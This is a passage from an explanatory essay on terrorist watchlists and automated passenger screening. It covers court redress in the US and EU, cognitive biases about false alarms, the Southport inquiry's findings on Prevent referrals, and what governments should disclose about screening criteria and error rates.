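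Judge Pillard, who had written the other ruling, dissented. She pointed out that the Threat Screening Center makes the watchlist decision and that nothing in the record showed that it routinely gives the TSA all its evidence. An appeals court reviewing the TSA's decision sees only what the TSA had. The trial court could examine the center's decision, but it must wait, so there may be evidence about Khalid that no court can review while the TSA's order stands.

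The majority replied that this gap is temporary. Khalid can file a new inquiry after his next travel problem, or sue over the center's next decision to keep him on the watchlist. Pillard agreed that Khalid has these options. But he was barred from boarding in 2019, and seven years later the courts have only told him to start again.

Halil Demir, who runs a nonprofit, must also split his case between two courts. In Bloomberg Law's *Terror Watchlist Case Belongs in District Court, Challenger Says* (2026), his lawyer says that Demir does not know which agency put him on the list or why. After a hearing in May 2026, the Seventh Circuit sent one of his claims back to a trial court, but held that he must challenge the redress programme in an appeals court.

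### The FBI's request for predictive tools

While these cases continued, the FBI began looking for software that could change how the center handles its data. On 27 March 2026 it published *Threat Screening Center AI Enhancement*, a market research notice, to ask companies what they could offer, without awarding a contract. The FBI wanted to automate repetitive work with large amounts of data, including searching outside systems for details missing from its own.

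Govly, a website about government contracts, lists six capabilities in the request. Five involve searching, summarising, reporting and displaying information, and the sixth is predictive modelling. The magazine Reason obtained procurement documents and concluded that the center wants AI "to help predict who might be a terrorist". But the passage it quotes is narrower, describing software that compares new data with existing records to predict where more relevant information may be found.

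Software that looks for similar records could harm innocent people. It might attach Elena's details to Jelena Markovic's file, and every system that uses the file would then flag Elena. The FBI also asked for the software to record where each piece of information came from. If the software does this well, staff could trace the bad entry and remove it from every file that contains it.

Coin Center's *The FBI wants to use predictive AI for its watchlist* asks whether such tools could take people's political beliefs into account. The FBI says agencies may not list someone solely because of race, ethnicity, religion or constitutionally protected beliefs and activities. This is a concern partly because the request cites National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), a name that two documents share. The 2017 memorandum expanded the sharing of information about people and groups on watchlists.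 The 2025 memorandum directs agencies to counter domestic terrorism and political violence, and names themes such as "anti-capitalism". According to Reason, the request probably refers to the 2017 memorandum, which fits a notice about sharing and searching data. But Reason also reports that the center is helping to carry out the 2025 memorandum, so the same tools could eventually serve both.

### When a European authority checks the file

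In the EU, the 2016 directive on police data gives people a right to ask what the police hold about them and to have errors corrected. The police may refuse to answer if doing so would endanger an investigation or public security. Under Article 17, the person can then ask the national data protection authority to inspect the file for them, which is known as indirect access. The authority must at least tell the person that it has made the necessary checks and that they may go to court.

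In 2016 Belgian officials refused a security clearance to a man who needed it to help set up an event in Brussels, because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He later asked the authority that oversees police data protection in Belgium to check his data, and it replied only that it had done so. He and Ligue des droits humains, the association that also challenged passenger screening, took the authority to court.

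In *Ligue des droits humains v. Organe de contrôle de l'information policière* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that when a regulator tells a person only that it has carried out checks, that reply is a binding decision, which a court must be able to review. The regulator should tell the person more than this minimum where the public interest allows. If it does not, the court must still be able to examine the regulator's reasons and the evidence behind them.

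| | US redress programme | Indirect access under EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Only US persons on the No Fly List learn that they are listed | The person learns that a check took place, but not always whether the police hold a file |
| Reasons | An unclassified summary for the same group, where possible | Often none, unless the authority can safely give them |
| Independent decision | The center reviews its own list. The TSA decides No Fly appeals, and courts defer to it | An authority independent of the police checks the file, and a court can review its decision |
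| Speed | GAO found that overall time limits were missing | Article 17 sets no deadline |
| Copied data | The center sends updates to US agencies, but the redress programme cannot make foreign governments delete their copies | Police must tell recipients about a correction, and recipients must correct or erase their copies |

The European route is more independent and handles copied data better, at least on paper. Independent oversight has also weakened in the United States. The oversight board that counted the people on the watchlist had proposed improvements to redress, but by April 2026 it had only one member left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

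The US programme is better at giving reasons, but only to the few people who can use its extra stages. Both are slow. The European directive also excludes national security work, so a person on an intelligence service's list depends on whatever national law provides.

Indirect access would suit Elena well. A regulator could open Jelena Markovic's file, see that the two women have different dates of birth, and have the police separate their records without telling Elena anything about the investigation.

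It would help Tomas less, because the file may accurately record what the informant said. Under the directive's recitals, the duty of accuracy for statements such as testimony covers the fact that someone made the statement, not whether it was true. The regulator could still ask whether the police have good enough grounds to keep the entry after eight years. But it would need to hear from Tomas to discover that the informant named the wrong man. It could ask him where he was on the day of the alleged meeting without saying who reported it, though if only two people were supposed to have been there, the question might reveal who the informant was.

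## Why do people misjudge false alarms and missed attacks?

People tend to overestimate how likely an alert is to be correct, and to think after an attack that somebody should have seen it coming. Psychologists have produced both mistakes in experiments, mostly with medical and legal examples. It is less certain how far these mistakes explain public attitudes to screening. Some attitudes that look like errors may be deliberate choices, and some attacks really were preventable.

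### Reading an alert as near-proof

Base-rate neglect is the habit of judging evidence for something without considering how common that thing is. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. The question was how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if you know nothing else about them. The answer is about 2%, because 1,000 people include one patient and about 50 healthy people who test positive. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%.

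An officer who reasoned like those 27 would treat almost every flagged passenger as dangerous. The wording may have misled some of the 27, though, because "false positive rate" can sound like the share of positive results that are wrong, which would make 95% the correct answer.

More people answer correctly when a problem uses natural frequencies, which are counts of people instead of percentages. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) gave the Harvard problem to students at Stanford. With the original wording, 12% answered correctly. When the researchers described how many people out of 1,000 were ill and how many healthy people tested positive, 76% did. The second version also explained what a false positive was, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of similar experiments and found a smaller typical gain, from about 4% correct with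 probabilities to about 24% with natural frequencies.

Since three quarters of people still got the answer wrong, it is safer to do the calculation for them. For example, the EU's 2019 passenger data show that officers dismissed about 810 of every 1,000 people flagged. Readers can understand that without knowing Bayes' rule. Whether 810 dismissed alerts are too many is a question about values.

### Judging a decision by what happened next

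Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked participants to judge a city's decision about whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged it in advance, 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify the cost. Others were told that the city had gone without the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Warning some participants about hindsight and asking them to resist it made no significant difference.

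Outcome bias is slightly different. A person may know exactly how risky a decision was and still think worse of it because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Although the stated risk was the same in both cases, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

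Both experiments were small and neither concerned terrorism, but the biases would probably also affect an officer who reviews alerts. If the officer dismisses alerts about several thousand passengers and one of them later carries out an attack, the decision to dismiss that passenger's alert will look careless even if nothing in the booking set it apart from the others.

People also receive lopsided evidence, which would mislead even a perfect reasoner. In *Lessons for Prevent*, Anderson (2025) reviewed Prevent, a British programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists. He points out that its failures get wide publicity, while its successes are unknowable because the people it diverted from violence go on with their lives. Wrongly flagged air passengers are just as invisible, since most never find out that an officer examined their records. The public therefore hears about missed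 attackers but not about prevented attacks or false alarms.

### How many false alarms would Finns accept?

Wernick and colleagues tried to measure public tolerance directly. From 12 to 28 April 2023, a Finnish market research company surveyed 1,550 adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender and region. It asked 772 of them about air travel and 778 about ferries.

Each respondent read about a single departure with 200 passengers. Software had flagged some of them, and police had then examined those passengers' personal information. The number who were real criminal threats varied from 0 to 4 between respondents, and the number of false alarms from 1 to 30. Artificial passport photographs made the flagged passengers seem more like real people. Respondents then chose between two statements. One prioritized identifying threats even if that meant more false alarms, and the other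 prioritized innocent passengers' privacy even if that meant fewer alerts about threats.

The researchers treated each choice as a clue to the number the person would accept. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose security presumably had a limit above 10, while someone who chose privacy had a limit below it. A statistical model combined these clues into the following estimates:

| | All respondents | Women | Men |
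|---|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 25.8 (12.9%) | 29.4 (14.7%) | 22.9 (11.4%) |
| Ferry travel | 22.1 (11.1%) | 24.9 (12.5%) | 19.4 (9.7%) |

The percentages are shares of the 200 passengers. The paper's summary gives 14.7% for air and 9.7% for sea, which are the figures for women who fly and men who take ferries. Quoting them together makes the gap between air and sea look almost three times as wide as it is.

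The model uses logarithms, so each estimate is a median. An estimate of about 26 false alarms per flight means that half the respondents would want fewer and half would accept more, which is far from general consent. The rate is still high, about 27 times the share of passengers whose alerts EU officers dismissed in 2019. Wernick and colleagues calculate that checking people at roughly this rate on flights into and out of the EU would require about 140,000 manual checks a day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for about 2,900 officers.

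The number of real threats in the story had no detectable effect on respondents' answers (p = 0.42). They were about as tolerant of false alarms when a flight had four criminals on board as when it had none. Under the cost rule discussed earlier, catching more threats should justify more false alarms, so this looks like base-rate neglect. But respondents may have reasoned that one flight is weak evidence about a system that screens thousands, or that screening deters criminals from booking.

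### What the Finnish figures leave out

No respondent read a story with more than 30 false alarms, and the estimate for women who fly is 29.4. Estimates this close to the maximum depend heavily on the model's assumption about how tolerance is distributed, which a survey that went up to 100 could have tested. The two statements may also have measured something broader than how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Someone who puts security first on principle would choose the first statement whether the story mentioned three false alarms or thirty.

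The false alarms in the story were also unusually mild. Police cleared every innocent passenger, who then boarded without knowing that anyone had looked at their files. The researchers assumed perfect review because they had no data on its accuracy, and they acknowledge that this is the best case. The respondents therefore accepted, at most, a silent check of someone's records, not an hour of questioning like Elena's or eight years of searches like Tomas's.

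Nobody read about a missed threat either, such as a criminal who boarded unflagged. Wernick and colleagues think people who read about one would be more likely to question the procedure. They might demand more screening or lose faith in it. The story also made real threats far more common than they are. One criminal among 200 passengers is 5,000 times the base rate in the invented airline example.

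Finns trust their police and other authorities more than people in most countries do. Only 2.1% of the respondents, about 33 people, said they belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. That is too few to show whether the people most likely to attract suspicion are as relaxed as everyone else. Wernick and colleagues suggest that many respondents thought of false alarms as something that happens to others. If so, the survey measured how much intrusion on a minority the majority will accept.

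### British and American attitudes

British air passengers also tolerate security screening. In *Air passenger experience of security screening 2025*, based on a survey at selected UK airports, 93% agreed that any inconvenience from screening was acceptable. But 63% had queued for five minutes or less, and everybody goes through the same scanners. The survey covered people who were flying that day, so it missed anyone who had given up flying to avoid being stopped.

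An online study, *The perceived costs and benefits that drive the acceptability of risk-based security*, looked at airport checks that are lighter for passengers officials consider low-risk. Whether people accepted such checks depended mainly on whether they thought them secure, fair and comfortable. Fairness is much more of an issue when a system sorts passengers by risk than when everyone gets the same check.

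Anderson cites a 2020 survey of British Muslims, whom critics often describe as Prevent's main targets. More than half had never heard of the programme. After a neutral explanation, 80% supported it with or without reservations, compared with 85% of the wider population. Support expressed just after hearing a description is weak evidence of how people would feel if a teacher referred their son to the programme. Even so, the survey counts against the assumption that communities under suspicion must oppose all screening.

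Many people do not share the criminal law's strong preference for avoiding wrongful convictions. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, surveyed more than 12,000 Americans about convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one. A majority considered these mistakes equally bad, and a sizeable minority thought the wrongful acquittal was worse. In mock trials, people who rejected Blackstone's view that it is better to let the guilty escape than to punish the innocent were more willing to convict.

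This is a disagreement about values, so teaching people probability would not resolve it. Some of the Finns who accepted 26 false alarms may have fully understood the trade-off. A court cannot drop the presumption of innocence because a majority weighs errors differently, but a legislature that assumes voters agree with Blackstone when it sets thresholds may be wrong.

### Southport: an attacker the authorities knew

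On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and wounded eight other children and two adults. The Southport Inquiry (2026), led by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, refers to him only as AR. Teachers, rather than a computer, had flagged him. They referred him to Prevent three times, and counter-terrorism police closed the case each time. Like officers who review automated alerts, the police handling those referrals had to find a few dangerous people among thousands of names.

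In October 2019, when AR was 13, he told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill another pupil. He admitted to police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times, and the school expelled him. Staff at his next school, The Acorns, found him reading about school shootings and made the first referral on 5 December. Six days later he returned to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife, looking for the pupil he had talked of killing. He attacked another boy at random.

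An assessor then recommended involving Channel, the part of Prevent that arranges support such as mentoring through a panel of local agencies. The case officer and a supervisor kept the case with the police instead. Officers interviewed AR at home, saw no sign of an extremist ideology and closed the case in January 2020. The Acorns referred AR twice more in 2021, first over social media posts about Colonel Gaddafi and then because he had searched for London Bridge in class and talked intensely about the IRA and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

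In March 2022 AR went missing from home. Police found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. They did not arrest him. After the 2024 attack, investigators learned that he had bought seeds for making the poison ricin and downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual.

### How many others looked like him?

Officers in 2019 saw this case among many others, although it seems to lead straight to Southport when the story is told in that order. According to Anderson, Prevent received 3,203 referrals that year of people whose ideology was mixed, unstable or unclear, and Channel took on 127 (4%). If one of the 3,203 was going to kill, and officers knew only that he belonged to this group, they would have had to take on all 3,203 to be sure of including him.

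The group has grown since the attack. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* reports nearly 10,000 referrals in the year to September 2025, 39% more than the year before. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* counts 818 that concerned a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks, the category that fits AR best. Attacks like Southport are so rare that very few of these people, and perhaps none, will carry one out.

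Some details that seem most telling after an attack are also common. The Southport inquiry found that the attacker, AR, dominated his parents, who were too frightened or too protective to set limits. But according to the Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry*, parents who live in fear of their children are prominent among Channel's cases, and most of those cases involve boys in late adolescence.

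Anderson accepts that few of the referrals with unclear ideologies were as worrying as AR's. A boy who has carried a knife to school ten times, named a victim and then attacked somebody belongs to a much smaller group than the 3,203. Nobody has published the size of that group or how many of its members went on to hurt anyone. Those figures can't be found by an inquiry that works backwards from one attacker.

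### Which mistakes were avoidable?

Some attacks would be missed at any threshold. Prevent can only consider people who have been referred to it, and Anderson notes that several past attackers had never come to its attention. A referral can also fail to prevent an attack. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP David Amess in 2021, had met every threshold seven years earlier, when his school referred him and Channel took him on. But he hid his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor, and nobody arranged the other sessions that police had ordered. Anderson doubts that even a full course of mentoring would necessarily have stopped him.

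On their own, AR's second and third referrals also described behaviour that many harmless teenagers share. A threshold low enough to catch a boy for searching for London Bridge would also catch a great many history students. Even if Channel had offered him a mentor, his parents might have refused consent.

The inquiry concentrated on mistakes of another kind, in which officials had the evidence or could easily have obtained it:

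- Police recorded AR's surname wrongly in 2021, with a different misspelling for each referral. The supervisor who approved closing the second case could not find the first.
- The Acorns had a record of AR's web searches from one day in November 2019. It would have shown that he lied to police about them, but counter-terrorism officers did not chase it properly.
- The two constables who dealt with him on the bus were still in their probationary period and knew very little about his past.
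- Agencies passed the case around in what the inquiry calls a "merry-go-round" of referrals and closures, and none took charge of the danger he posed to other people.

Avoiding these failures would not have required a lower threshold. Searching for a name under its likely spellings brings up an existing file without adding an innocent teenager to the caseload. The bus incident is the clearest example, because a person who carries a knife in public and says he wants to stab someone gives police grounds to act through his own conduct, whatever the base rate among boys his age. The inquiry found that officers with even a basic grasp of the boy's history would have arrested him, and would very probably have searched his home and found the ricin seeds.

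It concluded that suitable arrangements and reasonable resources, if in place from December 2019, would have been "highly likely" to prevent the attack. It also found that the attack would not have happened if his parents had reported what they learned in the final week, when they knew he was collecting weapons.

### Is the inquiry itself free of hindsight?

The Lead's *Victims at the heart of a damning inquiry* reports that Fulford said he reached his view while "putting out of mind the so called benefits of hindsight". A warning did not help Kamin and Rachlinski's participants set hindsight aside, and a judge's training may or may not help.

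Records from the time are better evidence than good intentions. On 4 December 2019, a week before the hockey stick attack, The Acorns wrote to police that there was "potential for a serious incident" without the right support. Neither The Acorns nor the assessor who recommended Channel that month knew about the later Southport attack. The rules then allowed officers to close a case at the first stage only if they had reasonable grounds to believe it raised no Prevent concerns. Anderson finds it hard to see how AR's case could have met that test.

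These records only partly solve the problem, because schools may send many such warnings about pupils who never hurt anyone, and inquiries read only the ones that came true. Professionals also disagree more than the verdict suggests. Some police officers told Anderson after the attack that AR's case had not necessarily been suitable for Channel, because he had no clear ideology.

A blind test would distinguish between the two explanations. Officers from other regions could read AR's file as it stood in January 2020, mixed with the files of other boys from that year, and say which cases they would have kept open. Counter-terrorism police did something similar in 2024, when they sent test cases to their regional teams to see how much decisions varied. The second phase of the inquiry, which began in July 2026, would be a good place to commission such a test because it is examining how authorities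 identify and manage people fixated on violence.

### When officials call a failure inevitable

Anyone who decided in July 2024 that the authorities must have failed, simply because three children were dead, reasoned badly but was right. A conclusion can be true even if someone reached it through bias. Other reactions were mistaken, such as those of rioters in several English towns who acted partly on false claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker.

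Officials can make the opposite mistake by using a general truth about prediction to excuse what an officer did with a particular file. Anderson rightly writes that nobody should expect Prevent to find every future terrorist, and counter-terrorism police rightly argued in a submission to the Southport Inquiry (2025) that Prevent is not "a coercive or investigative tool". Neither fact explains why a name was misspelled or a browsing history went unexamined.

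Police could misuse the 4% figure in the same way, by arguing that AR would probably have been turned away whatever his case officer did, because 24 of every 25 similar referrals never reached Channel. The figure records how officers were deciding at the time. If they were closing cases too readily, it reflects that mistake and can't be used to defend it.

A fairer way to test a claim of inevitability is to ask how much preventing the attack would have burdened everyone else. If officers would have had to intervene in the lives of 3,000 teenagers, the miss may be the result of a threshold that society has good reason to keep. The burden would have been close to nothing if they only had to open a file they already held. The same question applies to automated screening, where missing an attacker whose booking looked like a million others is a different kind of failure from leaving an alert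 about an attacker unread.

After the inquiry reported, Counter Terrorism Policing expressed its "deepest regret" for contributing to a "collective failure" to manage the risk. Such an admission is easier once an inquiry has established the facts. False positives almost never lead to an inquiry, so an agency that wrongly flags thousands of people faces little pressure to separate the unavoidable errors from the careless ones.

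### What errors and candour do to trust

Experiencing an error probably damages trust more than good treatment builds it. In surveys of Chicago residents, Skogan (2006) found that a bad encounter with police affected people's confidence in the police four to fourteen times as much as a good one. The surveys can't fully separate cause from effect, because people who already distrust the police may be quicker to describe an encounter as bad. If the finding holds at airports, a polite apology to Elena would only partly repair the harm of stopping her.

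People may forgive a computer's mistakes less readily than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, including wrong ones, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. A screening system whose errors are made public could therefore lose support to human screeners who make more mistakes.

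The best evidence on candour comes from public health. Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested vaccine messages in experiments with more than 13,000 adults in the United States and Denmark. Messages that openly described a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine. In experiments with 5,780 participants, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a number's margin of uncertainty reduced trust in the number only slightly.

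This suggests that admitting errors could raise trust in a screening agency while lowering support for its system. The comparison is loose because people can decline a vaccine but not the screening of their bookings, and neither set of experiments included questions about an authority that had wronged someone.

Southport is a real case of candour, but its effect is hard to interpret. In February 2025 police and the Home Office published their internal review of AR's referrals, a move that Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack* (2025) called an "unprecedented step". Referrals to Prevent then rose to a record high. Teachers and parents may have trusted the programme more after it admitted its mistakes, but they may equally have been frightened by the attack or heard of Prevent for the first time. ASIS International reports that the rise was partly due to greater public awareness.

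More referrals also mean more cases closed without further action. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 79% of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 went no further in the programme. Most of those decisions may have been right, but a teacher who reports a worrying pupil and gets the case straight back cannot tell whether the dismissal was sound or careless, and this happened to The Acorns three times.

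## What should citizens be told about screening and its errors?

A government can usually tell the public that a screening system exists, which law allows it and how often it is wrong without helping an attacker. It has better reasons to keep the detailed criteria secret, though judges and inspectors still need to see them. Telling a particular person about an alert can ruin an ongoing investigation, but that risk lessens once the investigation ends. A reason for withholding one of these kinds of information often doesn't justify withholding the others.

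| What a government could disclose | Example from Elena's case | Main reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists, and its legal basis | Austria compares airline bookings with police databases under the PNR Directive | Suspects may switch to something nobody monitors |
| Error rates and threshold policy | Officers dismiss about four in five alerts | Known weaknesses may encourage attackers |
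| Detailed criteria | How closely a name must resemble "Markovic" to count as a match | People can adapt to the criteria |
| Whether a particular person was flagged | Elena's booking matched Jelena Markovic's file | A real suspect gets a warning |

### Defending secrecy in public

Immanuel Kant proposed in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while its principle was secret. Comparing every booking with a list of wanted people passes this test, because the comparison will still work after a minister announces it. If officers chose to question the people least likely to complain, announcing that principle would probably end the practice. Kant recognised that passing the test does not make a policy just, since a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an injustice and carry it out anyway.

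In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that citizens of a just society actually know the principles that govern their main institutions, and know that other citizens accept them too. He was writing about constitutions and economies, but the idea also applies to airport screening. A screening threshold determines how many innocent people officers will question for everyone's safety, and people can hardly accept that burden as fair if nobody tells them how large it is.

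Some policies that most citizens want would fail if officials disclosed them in full. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy secret only if they have justified the secrecy in an open process, not just because they could have justified it if asked. Police who use unmarked cars to catch speeding drivers, for example, can't publish where the cars are, but the public can debate whether police should use them. By the same reasoning, an agency that hides its screening criteria has to admit that it hides them, give its reasons and let legislators overrule it.

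The people in that debate don't know the criteria, so they can't tell whether secrecy protects a good rule or hides a bad one. They need an independent reviewer to read the criteria and report on them in general terms.

### The existence of a system

European human rights law already requires governments to disclose the rules for secret surveillance. Any intrusion on privacy must be "in accordance with the law", which means people must be able to read the law and foresee its effects. The leading judgment is *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), from the European Court of Human Rights. Zakharov, a Russian editor, complained that the security services could listen to anyone's mobile phone without proper safeguards, though he could not show that anyone had listened to his. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*, the court accepted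 that the mere existence of secret surveillance can, under certain conditions, make someone a victim, and it unanimously found a violation.

Foreseeability has a special meaning in these cases. The law does not have to let people predict when the police will listen to them, because they could then change their behaviour to avoid it. It does have to state clearly in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may use the power. For phone tapping, the European Court of Human Rights requires the law to specify:

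- the offences that can justify it and the categories of people it can cover
- how long it can last
- how officials examine, use and store what they collect
- what precautions they take when they share it, and when they must delete it.

Russia had published most of its rules, but not some annexes to a ministerial order, which it considered technical. They required phone companies to give the authorities direct access to all users' calls and to keep no record of interceptions. The court held that rules with such an effect on privacy must be open to the public. A matching formula or a storage setting in a screening system can seem just as technical but still determine who gets questioned.

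The court applied the same idea to mass surveillance in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about British agencies that intercepted international communications in bulk. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk to look for threats, and said that reasonable suspicion matters less when the purpose is preventive. But the law must still set out the grounds for bulk interception and the circumstances in which it might capture someone's messages. Most official reports had criticised the British legislation as unclear, but the court found it accessible because a public code approved by Parliament made clear that bulk interception was taking place and described how it worked.

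Both judgments concern communications rather than travel bookings or faces, but their reasoning about secret powers applies to screening too. An agency can object that suspects will abandon any channel they know it monitors. This objection is weak for airline screening, since the PNR Directive has been public from the start. It is stronger for a new method that nobody suspects. Even then, the agency can usually disclose the kind of data it is allowed to search without describing every search. The people whose phone records were used in SKYNET learned of the programme only from leaked slides.

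People may not know about a screening system even when the law behind it is published. Under the PNR Directive's recitals, passengers should receive accurate information about the collection of their booking data, and it should be easy to find and understand. Wernick and colleagues note that airlines generally put this information in their privacy notices. One line on the booking page, such as "Austrian authorities will check this booking against police databases", would probably reach far more passengers.

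People also cannot learn from a published law which systems their local police use, or whether those include risk scores. The EU's AI Act provides for a register of high-risk AI systems, but systems for policing and border control go into a non-public section open to the European Commission and national supervisors. This seems more secretive than the evasion argument requires, because a public register could list a system's name, maker and purpose without its criteria. Under Thompson's principle, legislators who wanted to keep even those facts secret would need to explain publicly why.

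### Error rates and the threshold policy

Under the PNR Directive, EU states must send the Commission yearly statistics, including how many passengers they identified for further examination. Wernick and colleagues point out that states do not have to report rates of false positives or false negatives. A state can therefore comply fully without disclosing how many alerts its officers dismissed.

EDRi (2020) complained of an "appalling lack of evidence" in the Commission's review of the directive, which seemed to rely solely on information from the member states. The criticism is fair regarding the review's lack of independence, but the review is also the source of the EU's 81% dismissal rate. An attacker could learn from that figure that most alerts are wrong, but not how to avoid triggering one.

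Detection rates are more sensitive. If a government publishes that its system misses six out of ten attackers, some people may decide to risk an attack, so an agency that relies on deterrence may prefer to let them overestimate the system. But legislators need the figure to decide whether screening is worth the harm it does to innocent people. The agency could give exact test results to a parliamentary committee in private, and publish only whether the system met a minimum standard the committee had set. That would be less informative than the full figure, but much better than asking the public to assume that the system works.

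A threshold policy covers who chooses the threshold, what precision they require before officers may question someone, and when they review it. An attacker can't learn from this policy what triggers an alert. Even publishing the exact threshold may be harmless on its own. The UK government publishes the score above which its port cameras report a face match, and a passer-by can't use that number to work out their own score. If the score counted suspicious features in a booking, publishing the threshold would be riskier, though someone who didn't know the features could still do little with it.

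Error rates can embarrass agencies, which gives them another reason to keep the rates secret. The Home Office's summary of its face-matching test left out the error rates for each ethnic group, and it is hard to see how those rates would have helped anyone avoid a match. Publishing errors may reduce public support for a system somewhat, as the earlier evidence on candour suggests. But a government that hides the figures for that reason fails Kant's test, because it is protecting its policy from voters.

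### The detailed criteria

The risk of evasion is a much stronger reason to withhold screening criteria than to withhold error rates. If people can learn which features trigger an alert, some of the system's targets will avoid them. Innocent travellers have no reason to do so and will keep triggering alerts. In the earlier example of 500 million journeys, if half of the detected targets adapted, correct alerts would fall from 450 to 225 while false alerts stayed the same. Precision would fall by half, and the agency could not undo the disclosure.

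This is a reason to withhold criteria from the public while they are in use, but not from people bound to secrecy. The argument is also weaker for features that are hard to change and for criteria that an agency has abandoned. An agency could publish its abandoned criteria after some years if its current criteria were different enough.

Secrecy can also hide bad rules. *What is the EU PNR Directive?*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, warns that a program may use a passenger's choice of meal as a proxy for religion. Authorities can disclose an algorithm to inspectors without publishing it, so the paper goes too far when it argues that nobody can verify an undisclosed algorithm. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that each passenger information unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and that the national supervisory authority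 may examine them too. Either could discover a rule about meals, although the public would have to trust them to look for it.

*Big Brother Watch* shows how much detail an outside body needs. Intelligence agencies search intercepted messages with selectors, such as a person's email address. The British and Dutch governments argued that having to justify selectors in advance would seriously restrict bulk interception. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a warrant need not list every selector, but held that an independent body must authorise the operation and know at least the types of selector involved. Someone inside the agency must also approve any selector linked to an identifiable person before it is used.

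The UK had done none of this. Ministers signed the warrants, and the applications did not mention types of selector. Analysts recorded why each selector was necessary by choosing from a drop-down menu and adding a few words, and an independent commissioner could audit these records. The commissioner was impressed by them, but the court did not accept later audits as a substitute for prior approval. According to the court's press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the judges unanimously found that the bulk interception regime breached the right to privacy.

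### When the insiders cannot understand the software either

All these arrangements work only if the people allowed to see the criteria can understand them. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), a book about AI in US national security agencies, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks questions whether they can. Classification already prevents the public from seeing what these agencies do, so democracies rely on insiders, such as agency lawyers, legislators with security clearance and judges who read secret evidence. AI puts a second black box inside this secret system, because even these insiders may be unable to tell why a program reached its conclusion. They then struggle to check whether the agency acted lawfully and competently, or had good reasons for what it did.

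Deeks's argument weakens Thompson's solution. Suppose legislators agree in open debate that an agency may keep its risk scores secret as long as a committee inspects them. If the committee's experts find only millions of numerical weights, the public has given up its own scrutiny and gained very little. The problem is much smaller for list matching and fixed rules, which an inspector can read.

Inspectors can still discover that a system performs badly without following every calculation. They can give it records of invented travellers who differ in only one respect, such as place of birth, and see whether the scores change. They can also compare last year's scores with what officers later found out about those people. These tests show whether the system is accurate and treats groups alike, but they will not always reveal why it flagged Tomas.

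### Explaining an alert without revealing the rule

In its 2022 judgment on passenger screening, the Court of Justice of the European Union tried to reconcile secret criteria with a passenger's right to go to court. The court held that the authorities must make sure the person concerned can understand how the criteria and the programs work, though they do not necessarily have to reveal either at that stage. The explanation must be good enough for the person to decide, "with full knowledge of the relevant facts", whether to go to court. The same applies to the criteria officers use when they review alerts.

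More information becomes available if the person goes to court. The judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs operate. The person must be able to examine them too, except where this would threaten state security.

The judgment does not include a sample explanation. For Elena's name match, the police might write that their software accepts near spellings, and that her name and year of birth resembled those of a wanted person. If a rule had flagged her, they might write that the software looks at when and how passengers buy their tickets. She could then mention her mother's sudden illness, although she would not know the exact combination of features that flagged her. A dishonest passenger would also learn something from that explanation, but much less than from the rule itself.

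Telling Elena that "the system identified a risk" would not meet the court's standard, because she could not judge from it whether she had a case. *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, 2023) opens with a similar example based on US practice. A consular officer tells a traveller that an algorithm has identified a security threat. The officer does not know what triggered it, but guesses that it could be the traveller's contacts, the places they have been or some pattern linking the two. To clear their name, the traveller is supposed to hand over 15 years of travel history and the contact details of everyone in their network.

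According to Brouwer and colleagues, Evelien Brouwer expects that individuals and courts will still find discrimination difficult to detect and prove, even with the court's safeguards. An explanation given to one passenger can't show whether a rule mostly flags people of one origin. Published error rates for different groups could show this even if the rule stayed secret, so better statistics would partly make up for less disclosure of the criteria.

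The right to an explanation also does not help the many flagged passengers who never learn of the alert. Wernick and colleagues add that Finnish law keeps the detailed workings of the software secret, so a passenger may be able to find out what data the police hold but not how the program used them.

### Telling people that they were flagged

A suspect who learns of an alert may destroy evidence, flee or work out who informed on them, which is a strong reason to keep alerts secret during an investigation. In *Zakharov*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that people cannot take part in reviewing surveillance while officials are ordering it or carrying it out. It therefore required other safeguards at those stages, preferably supervision by a judge.

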